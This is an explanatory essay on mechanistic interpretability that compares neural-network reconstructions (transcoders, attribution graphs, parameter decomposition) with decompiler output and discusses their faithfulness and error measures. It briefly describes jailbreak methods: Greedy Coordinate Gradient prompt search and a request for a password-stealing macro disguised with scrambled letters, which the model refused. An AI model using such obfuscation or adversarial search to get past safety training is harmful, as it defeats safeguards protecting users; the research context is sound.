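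The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training, even with the vectors cut to four dimensions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. The compressed vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions the network needed for new patterns.

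A second simplification, which needed no training data, made the attention module use only its top-scoring position. It matched the original network well on unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in training, so someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting. The compressed version would have led them to underestimate how well the original handles unfamiliar patterns.

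Friedman and colleagues saw a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. When they compressed one attention head at a time, the simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement dropped most when they compressed a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. On repeated words, agreement was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable drop, so unfamiliar input doesn't always reduce agreement.

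These networks were tiny, and the simplifications changed attention, which a replacement model leaves unchanged. But the compression failed partly because it was fitted to a sample of familiar data, and researchers fit transcoders the same way. A later paper, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), uses sparse autoencoders to examine how transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests that the findings could help detect adversarial inputs.

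Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that a reconstruction can also fail on particular inputs within its own task. They tested three circuits, each a small set of network components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for a task. They ran each circuit's components on one prompt and replaced the rest of the network's contributions with those from an altered prompt. If the circuit does the task, the output should hardly change.

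| Task | Average KL divergence | 99.9th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two people receives an object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a code comment | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the first task often involved romantic objects, such as a necklace or a kiss. Parts of the network outside the circuit may become active in those contexts. The data contained only eight objects, so untested objects might produce worse cases. For the third task, the circuit's most likely answer matched the network's even in the ten worst cases.

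However, the averages are already very high, so these are not rare failures of otherwise accurate circuits. The test was also harsher than the ones researchers had designed the circuits for, because it combined prompts that differed in more ways.

### Searching for prompts on which the models differ

Sorting a random sample by KL divergence finds the worst prompts in the sample. A real search would use the result for one prompt to construct a worse one. Let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the original's prediction on a prompt $x$ and $q(\cdot \mid x)$ the replacement model's. The search looks for

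$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts that the researchers care about.

Researchers already have most of what they need to search for inputs on which a replacement model and the original differ. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a search for text that makes two language models respond differently. It adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. At each position in the text, the search uses one model's gradient to shortlist replacement tokens that should make a chosen output more likely. It then runs both models on the candidates and keeps the text for which they differ most in the probability of that output.

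For a replacement model, researchers could compute gradients through both networks and use them to change the prompt repeatedly until the divergence between the models stopped growing. They could confirm the result just by running both models on the final prompt. But a failed search would be weaker evidence that the models match than a completed symbolic comparison, because gradients only suggest promising changes and can't show that no other prompt would produce a larger divergence.

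The choice of $X$ would matter a great deal because an unrestricted search would probably end in nonsense strings, where a large difference may not matter to anyone. Researchers could limit $X$ to fluent text or to slightly altered prompts from real use.

Finding just any difference would also prove little, because the replacement model for the 18-layer network already chose a different token from the original on about half of the test prompts. A search would be more useful if it tested a specific conclusion. If researchers believed they had found the features behind a model's refusals, they could look for prompts on which the original refuses and the replacement model doesn't. They would have to use the full replacement model, since a local one always matches the original on its own prompt.

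No one seems to have published such a search for a replacement model. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the worst-case combination of components to switch off, but they hold the input fixed. Lindsey and colleagues list automated checks with synthetic and out-of-distribution inputs as an open problem in the field. They compared transcoder designs on 260 curated prompts.

An easier step would be to score replacement models separately on each kind of text that matters, such as memorised passages, source code, less common languages and disguised requests. With 1,000 randomly drawn prompts of each kind, researchers could bound each kind's failure rate instead of relying on an average that mostly reflects ordinary text. They would still have no bound for kinds of text they hadn't thought to include.

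## Can a reconstruction behave correctly and still show the wrong structure?

Yes, a reconstruction can match the original on every input and still take different steps, because many different programs can produce the same behaviour. In decompiled code, the different steps mostly make the reader's work harder. With a neural network, the steps are usually what the researcher wants to learn, so a reconstruction that gets them wrong fails to serve its main purpose.

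### A goto that nobody wrote

Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, give an example much like this one:

```c
if (a && b)
    puts("red");
puts("green");
if (b)
    puts("blue");
```

If `a` and `b` are both true at the first check, `b` must also be true at the second. The compiler GCC therefore copies `puts("green")` into the first branch and jumps from there past the second check, which saves an instruction. This optimisation is called jump threading. A decompiler that follows the resulting machine code produces:

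```c
if (a && b) {
    puts("red");
    puts("green");
    goto last;
}
puts("green");
if (b) {
last:
    puts("blue");
}
```

Both versions print the same lines for every combination of `a` and `b`. The second also accurately reflects the binary, which contains two copies of `puts("green")`. But the programmer didn't write the extra copy or the `goto`.

### From a graph of jumps to readable code

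Control-flow structuring turns a graph of jumps into `if` statements and loops. Many decompilers do it by matching patterns. They look for a small region of the graph that fits a known shape, such as a `while` loop, collapse it into a single node, and repeat. When no region fits, they turn one of the connections into a `goto` and continue.

A diamond in the control-flow graph is an `if` with an `else` only if its two branches have opposite conditions, so matching shapes alone is unsafe. Schwartz, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Native x86 Decompilation using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring*, pointed out that existing structuring algorithms could change what a program does. They designed one that preserves semantics and built it into a decompiler called Phoenix. On 107 programs from GNU Coreutils, Phoenix outperformed Hex-Rays on correctness by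 114% and recovered 30 times as much control structure as earlier published algorithms.

Phoenix still produced `goto`s where no pattern fitted. Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues (2015), in *No More Gotos*, counted 1,571 in Hex-Rays's output for one sample of the Zeus malware, or about one every 32 lines. Their decompiler, DREAM, produces none. For each block $n$, it works out the condition under which the program gets there:

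$$c(n) = \bigvee_{v \in \mathrm{Pred}(n)} \big(c(v) \wedge \tau(v, n)\big).$$

Here $v$ runs over the blocks that lead directly to $n$, and $\tau(v,n)$ is the condition for going from $v$ to $n$. DREAM puts each block inside an `if` with its condition, then looks for ways to combine them. In the example above, the program reaches `puts("blue")` either from the first branch or, if it skipped that branch, when `b` is true:

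$$(a \wedge b) \vee \big(\neg(a \wedge b) \wedge b\big) = b.$$

Working through the rest by hand gives this code:

```c
if (a && b) {
    puts("red");
    puts("green");
} else
    puts("green");
if (b)
    puts("blue");
```

The `goto` is gone, but the extra copy of `puts("green")` remains.

In larger functions, the conditions often don't simplify so well. Basque and colleagues compared three structuring algorithms on `schedule_job`, a function based on the Linux kernel's job scheduler. They measured each result's distance from the source by counting the changes needed to turn one control-flow graph into the other.

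| Version of `schedule_job` | `goto`s | Changes needed to match the source |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 0 |
| SAILR | 1 | 0 |
| Phoenix | 3 | 2 |
| DREAM | 0 | 21 |

DREAM's version behaves correctly, but it calls `fast_unlock` only if `a1 && (!a0 || EARLY_EXIT != a2)`. The source uses one `goto` to leave early, so its condition for that call is just `fast_job`.

### Reversing the compiler's changes

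The source code of version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 `goto`s. Basque and colleagues argue that a decompiler should keep the `goto`s that programmers wrote and remove only the ones that the compiler caused. They traced all 3,002 `goto`s in Hex-Rays's output for Coreutils to particular features of GCC. Turning off seven optimisations reduced the number to 602.

The SAILR algorithm extends Phoenix with steps that reverse these optimisations. If a `goto` shows that GCC has duplicated a statement, SAILR merges the copies. If GCC has merged several identical `return` statements into one, SAILR restores a separate `return` to each branch. According to angr's documentation, SAILR structures the function repeatedly so that it can take into account how the code would look at that point when making each decision.

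Basque and colleagues tested their structuring algorithm, SAILR, on 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages. For comparison, they reimplemented Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng, which removes `goto`s by copying code, because they could not run the original versions.

| | `goto`s | Average distance from source | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.6 | 8 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.5 | 8 |
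| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 22.6 | 8 |
| DREAM | 0 | 46.0 | 10 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.3 | 8 |

SAILR produced less than half as many `goto`s as Hex-Rays, but its code was no closer to the source by this measure. The measure is only approximate for large functions, and in one case it gave a distance of 306 when the true distance was as low as 4. The medians are close together, so the high averages for DREAM and rev.ng probably come from a minority of functions that they changed a lot.

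SAILR also merges some statements that GCC never duplicated. The binary alone can't always show which version the programmer wrote, so Basque and colleagues suggest using machine learning to predict the most likely structure. That would bring back the risk of guesses that read well but are wrong.

### Errors of meaning and departures in form

Dramko and colleagues call these departures readability issues and separate them from correctness issues. Their taxonomy has 15 main categories and 52 labels in all. A difference that leaves the meaning intact counts as a readability issue only when the decompiled version is an uncommon way to write C. Swapping the two branches of an `if` and reversing its condition doesn't count, because the result is still a common way to write C.

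One example is a two-line `while` loop that moves along a linked list until it finds the entry before a given object. The decompiler turned it into a `for` loop with an empty body and all the logic in its header. The new loop does the same thing, but few programmers would write it that way.

The next table shows how often three kinds of issue occurred when Dramko and colleagues ran four decompilers on the same 25 functions.

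| Issue | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | RetDec | angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression with a different meaning | 9 | 2 | 28 | 52 |
| Pointer arithmetic instead of a named field | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Extra variable | 14 | 16 | 24 | 16 |

Ghidra rarely changed the meaning of an expression, but its output differed in form from the source about as often as Hex-Rays's did. This small sample suggests that a low error rate is weak evidence of how closely the code resembles the source.

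In one category, two mistakes cancel out. The source calculates a position in an array of four-byte integers as `i * m`. The decompiler treats the array as single bytes and multiplies the position by four. The result is correct, but an analyst who fixed the type but not the expression would introduce a bug. The transcoders that corrected for one another's errors in the four-layer network had the same weakness.

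### A memorised feature that the network lacks

A decompiler's output can be compared with the structure of the binary or of the source code. SAILR is designed to depart from the binary's structure to match the source's more closely. A trained network has only its own structure, so if a replacement model shows different steps, the difference can't be explained as recovery of an original source.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that a replacement model can match a network's output while computing it differently, just as many different algorithms produce the same sorted list. This matters for transcoders, which are supposed to show how a layer computes its output, while sparse autoencoders only describe what a network's activations contain. Each transcoder has to match the network's result after a single layer, which limits how far its method can differ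 from the original's, but Olah's toy model shows that it can still differ.

The original is one layer that takes the absolute value of each entry in its input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

It needs two neurons per entry, one for positive numbers and one for negative. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$:

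$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original has no special handling for $p$, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original hasn't. The sparsity penalty favours this because the original's method needs three active features on $p$ and the datapoint feature needs only one. In Olah's experiments, whether such features formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

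A calculation with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ shows what goes wrong near $p$, assuming no other feature is active there. The table gives the first three entries.

| Input | Original's output | Datapoint feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The transcoder matches the original perfectly on $p$ itself. But a researcher reading the transcoder would conclude that the three entries depend on one another, even though the original handles each one separately.

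### Matching how outputs respond to inputs

The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the parts of the two Jacobians for the first three entries are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

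Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2.$$

In this example the penalty is 6 (1 for each off-diagonal entry), even though the output error is zero. Calculating the full matrices would take too much computing time in a large model, so Olah instead compares $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$ for random vectors $v$, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated entries were still slightly distorted.

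A transcoder can reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still change the Jacobian. Olah found that a tanh sparsity penalty helps prevent this.

Matching the Jacobian exactly may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones left over from the sharing. A transcoder that copied the weak patterns would be harder to read and no more informative. The penalty also applies only to the inputs used in training. In the earlier example of a layer whose second neuron never fires below 5, the layer and its transcoder have the same slope on all the training data, so Jacobian matching would not have revealed the problem.

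Olah describes the work as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce an unfaithful transcoder, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Two steps rewritten as one

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more room to depart from the original's method, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew its true steps. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer checks each pair:

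$$
\begin{aligned}
e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\
g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four activated on cases where one of the pairs did not differ. An attribution graph would therefore show the inputs leading straight to the answer. But in the real network, the answer depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and without them the second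 layer can never output 1. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network learned both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's decoder vectors end to end. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, this vector is only twice as long as it would be for one layer, because length grows with the square root of the number of layers. Reusing an early feature that is already active therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new one later.

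One critic of an early write-up asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers, and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than matching outputs, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still work differently. Another critic noted that a single layer is enough to compute this function. The researchers answered that the network uses two, and that a CLT is meant to show how the network solved the task.

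A one-step formula, made up for illustration, shows that both sides have a point:

$$i' = \sum_{s,\,t \in \{-1,\,1\}} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a - b) + t(c - d) - 3\big).$$

| a, b, c, d | Two-step network | One-step formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, −1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 2, −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two give the same output whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, including fractions, so no test of outputs for those inputs could tell them apart. They can disagree if any input is outside that range. Either can be used to predict outputs within the range, but the choice between them matters to someone who wants to know whether the network computes an intermediate result.

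A CLT is sometimes meant to skip layers. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues made with per-layer transcoders, one path runs through seven features for Copenhagen. In the CLT version, a single feature in layer 1 replaces all seven. The shorter graph is clearer and loses nothing if the layers along the path only pass on or strengthen the same information, but it hides a step if one of them turns that information into something new. The CLT's graph can look the same in both cases.

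Evidence from real language models suggests that a replacement model may show the wrong structure. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had active features spread roughly evenly across layers. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT attributed almost all of each prediction to features in the first two layers, but per-layer transcoders attributed it about equally to all layers.

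The two kinds of transcoder also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside features specific to the licence, while the CLT showed little more than a lookup from the licence's words. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, which favours the per-layer explanation. But nobody knows the true steps, so some of those shown by the per-layer transcoders may not be real.

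The researchers suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers would be penalised four times as much as writing to one. Someone who tried this on CLTs for the Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active features were spread across layers, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

### Features that change from run to run

If a feature corresponds to something in the network, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run contained one with a closely matching encoder and decoder. They also counted neuron features, whose encoder and decoder closely match those of a single neuron.

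| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 14% |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest transcoder recurred. Increasing the number of features from 256,000 to a million added only 1,600 recurring ones. Most of what a large transcoder shows at any moment therefore depends partly on its random initialization.

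The Jacobian gives a similar result. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP layer's, and almost all of it came from neuron features, which reached 0.3 on their own. All the other features together reached only about 0.05. In one transcoder design, many of these other features had stayed close to their random starting values, but in another, most of the features in use had moved well away from theirs.

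Shabalin and Piotrowski then started every encoder at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. The share of features with an encoder resembling a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, with little increase in reconstruction error. Two very different sets of features can reconstruct a layer about equally well, so reconstruction error is of little use in choosing between them.

This doesn't make every other feature an artefact. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons picked out the colour more clearly. Olah's point about shared neurons also means that we shouldn't expect even a good transcoder to match the Jacobian perfectly. But a feature that resembles no neuron, does not recur and contributes nothing to the Jacobian match is weak evidence about how the layer works.

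Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They regard this result as preliminary, but it fits the concern that CLTs introduce shortcuts that the original model lacks.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Parameter decomposition tries to prevent such inventions by building the reconstruction from the network's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' version, VPD, splits the weight matrices into simple pieces and uses a second network to predict how important each piece is for each token. For each token, the four-layer model needed an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use.

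Switching off all the unneeded pieces at once is too weak a test. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 1, someone could split that weight into pieces of 1, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and −5 together changes nothing, so they appear unneeded, but removing only the 5 changes the weight from 1 to −4.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the output stay nearly the same whichever unneeded pieces are removed, wholly or in part. Let $g_c$ be the predicted importance of piece $c$, from 0 to 1. The test multiplies that piece by

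$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and the output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. A piece with importance 1 always remains fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength. Ordinary programs pass the equivalent test, which is why Orion, the compiler-testing tool, can delete any combination of lines that did not run.

The stricter requirement rules out lookup tables. Someone could create a separate piece for every training input that gives the right output on that input, and mark it as unneeded on all others. One more piece, containing whatever remained, would make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every training output but reveal nothing about how the network computes them. It would pass a test with all the unneeded pieces off, but fail the stricter one because leaving some of them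 on would disrupt the output.

If a decomposition passes, explanations of single inputs can also be combined. The network will still handle two different sentences when the pieces needed for each are switched on together.

Checking every combination is impossible, so VPD's training uses random combinations and also searches for harmful ones, adjusting the $r_c$ step by step to increase the KL divergence from the original. Training on random combinations alone was not enough, because a search could still find much worse ones. Even when trained on both, VPD withstands only a limited search, since the divergence reaches 40 after 320 steps.

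Perfect resistance may be too strict a requirement, because parts of a network that play no real role on an input can still interfere slightly, and a thorough search can combine many of these effects until the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much resistance is enough, but they suggest judging it by the removals that researchers would actually make and the inputs they care about. They also note that finding the few weights a prediction needs is not the same as finding a simple account of what those weights compute.

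## Does a reconstruction show where it has failed?

A reconstruction shows only some of its failures. Decompilers mark much of the code they can't recover, and attribution graphs contain error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. But a decompiler can also write wrong code without warning, and error nodes don't cover the parts of the computation that attribution graphs aren't designed to explain.

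### What a decompiler leaves behind when it gives up

Ghidra and Hex-Rays use markers like these:

| Marker | Decompiler | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `WARNING: Could not recover jumptable` | Ghidra | It could not work out where a jump, usually from a switch statement, can lead |
| `halt_baddata()` | Ghidra | The code runs into bytes that are not valid instructions |
| `undefined4` | Ghidra | A four-byte value has no known type |
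| `__asm { ... }` | Hex-Rays | It could not express an instruction in C, so it left the assembly in place |
| `call analysis failed` | Hex-Rays | It could not determine the arguments of a call |
| `positive sp value has been found` | Hex-Rays | The stack pointer rose above its starting value |
| A variable shown in red | Hex-Rays | It could not assign variables to memory and registers without overlap |

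Some Hex-Rays messages mark a gap in otherwise readable code. Others, such as `call analysis failed`, appear when Hex-Rays cannot decompile the function at all. IDA, the disassembler that the Hex-Rays decompiler runs in, also lists problems under short codes. According to Hex-Rays, `BADSTACK` means IDA lost track of the stack pointer. `DECISION` means IDA itself chose whether to treat some bytes as instructions or data, so it marks a guess that may well be right.

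Most markers appear because the decompiler found a contradiction or reached something it couldn't process. Hex-Rays' *Troubleshooting* page describes a program that puts three values on the stack and then calls two functions, `f1` and `f2`. If IDA's records list three arguments for `f1` and one for `f2`, the calls need four values but only three are there, so the analysis fails. If the records instead list two arguments for `f1` and one for `f2`, when in fact `f1` takes all three and `f2` takes none, the total is correct and this check finds nothing wrong. The decompiled code can then pass the third value to the wrong function.

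Hex-Rays lists "incorrect output text" as a separate category from crashes and failure messages, and asks users to report it. The decompiler can't mark such errors because it hasn't detected them. Ghidra made an error of this kind when it changed 128 to −128. About 1% of the Ghidra functions that Zou and colleagues analysed contained a semantic error.

A decompiler can also omit code without marking the gap. According to the same Hex-Rays page, the message `exception analysis failed` should never appear, because the decompiler ignores exception handlers and the code related to them. If a program does something important in a handler, the decompiled function omits it but still looks complete.

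A switch statement often compiles to a table of addresses, called a jump table, and a jump that picks one of them. If Ghidra can't recover the table, it prints a warning, but it can also recover the wrong table. Lightrun's *decompiler misinterpreting x86 switch boundaries*, a copy of a 2022 bug report, shows Ghidra output in which a switch statement has only a default case. The user who reported the bug had turned off an option that removes unreachable code, and a Ghidra developer traced the fault partly to how that setting interacted with the switch analysis. The user identified the correct branches from the assembly.

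Checking a function's boundaries in Ghidra doesn't show what the decompiled version contains. Ghidra's *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler* explains that the decompiler ignores the stored boundaries when it follows control flow and works out the function's extent again.

The absence of markers is therefore weak evidence that code is correct. It is even weaker evidence for learned decompilers, which often replace the placeholders with guesses.

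### Error nodes

Each error node in an attribution graph holds the transcoder's error at one layer and token position. Researchers can calculate this error exactly because they have the original network to compare with. A decompiler has no correct source code to compare its output with, so it can't measure its errors this way.

Error nodes mark every reconstruction error in the MLP layers on the prompt. Each error node also shows how much was missed and which later features it affected, but not what was missed or where it came from. Edges lead from error nodes to features and outputs, but none lead into an error node, because nothing in the graph computes it. Ameisen and colleagues describe error nodes as popping "out of nowhere".

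Error nodes make the local replacement model match the original no matter how poor the transcoders are, and its output can depend heavily on them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which also have error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the circuit depended on a part that nobody had interpreted.

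### The replacement score and the completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both start from a matrix $A$ of the direct connections. Each row describes one node's inputs, and each entry is the absolute strength of one connection divided by the row's total, so each row adds up to 1.

Influence can also pass through intermediate nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it, and the influence matrix adds up all the paths between each pair of nodes:

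$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A very small graph has a token, an error node, a feature and an output. The output takes 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from the error node. The feature takes half its input from the token and half from the error node. With the nodes in the order token, error, feature, output, the matrices are

$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
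B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's total influence on the output. The token influences the output only through the feature, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The error node contributes 0.2 directly and another 0.4 through the feature.

The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. Here it is 0.40.

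The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its direct input that does not come from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself given a weight of 1:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67.$$

Completeness gives partial credit for a feature that is partly explained. The replacement score counts only paths that lead all the way back to the prompt, so it falls as paths get longer. If five steps in a row each take 90% of their input from nodes other than error nodes, completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

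### What the published scores measure

The next table gives published scores for several reconstructions.

| Reconstruction | Original | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Four CLT designs | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| CLTs from CLT-Forge | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

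The first two rows, from Ameisen and colleagues, are for one illustrative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They also found that moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs gave the largest improvement in average scores. The third row, from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is an average over 100 prompts, and the fourth is from Draye and colleagues. The original models and prompts differ, so the table can't show which research group has the best transcoders.

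On the "telephone" prompt, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT has a much higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37). Path length probably explains much of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders, but on a different prompt, so these lengths allow only a rough check. If each step kept a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the published values.

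A CLT can therefore raise its replacement score by taking shortcuts, including ones that the original network doesn't take. The CLT that learned a lookup table for the two-step XOR network reproduced both layers perfectly, so its error nodes were zero. It would score 1 on both measures even though it shows the wrong steps.

Using more features raises the scores too. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs. The one with the worst reconstruction left 32% of variance unexplained but had the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, while the others had 360 or fewer. In the extreme case, a graph built from all of a network's own neurons has a replacement score of 1, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note. Such a graph leaves nothing out, but it is no easier to understand than the network itself.

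Taking absolute values can also hide how much an error node matters. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node. The first two cancel, so the feature is active only because of the error node. In absolute value, 10 of the 11 units of input come from features, so the completeness calculation counts 91% of the input as explained.

People rarely read the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune the less influential nodes and count whatever they remove as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. In the table, the scores from Zhuo and colleagues are for unpruned graphs, while the two for the "telephone" prompt accompany graphs pruned at the default setting.

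### A refusal with no visible cause

Error nodes can make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for an office macro that would find and steal passwords, using scrambled letters and random capitals to get past its safety training. The model refused, and they built an attribution graph to find out why.

The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They couldn't tell, for example, whether the model had decoded the word for stealing data or had reacted to the strange spelling.

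Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. It is still a serious limitation, because disguised requests are among the cases that safety researchers most want to explain. At least the failure is easy to see. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present an open-source library for making these graphs in *circuit-tracer*, warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

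Error nodes may also be large in the middle layers, where researchers most need help. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT with ten active features in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. It left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Early features tend to respond to particular words and late features tend to promote particular words, while Ameisen and colleagues found more abstract features in the middle layers.

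### Gaps without error nodes

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed. At position $t$, an attention head adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W x_s$$

to the residual stream, where $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$, $W$ is a fixed matrix and $\alpha_{ts}$ is how much attention position $t$ pays to position $s$. The original network calculates $\alpha_{ts}$ from the vectors at both positions. The graph takes it as given. It can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the network moved it.

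The local replacement model uses the original model's attention values, so it makes no error in attention and no error node marks this gap. Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which the missing part is the most interesting.

In one example, the narrator of a text loved visiting Aunt Sally, and the text later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". Networks often do this with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. The attribution graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the network attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, which older methods could show.

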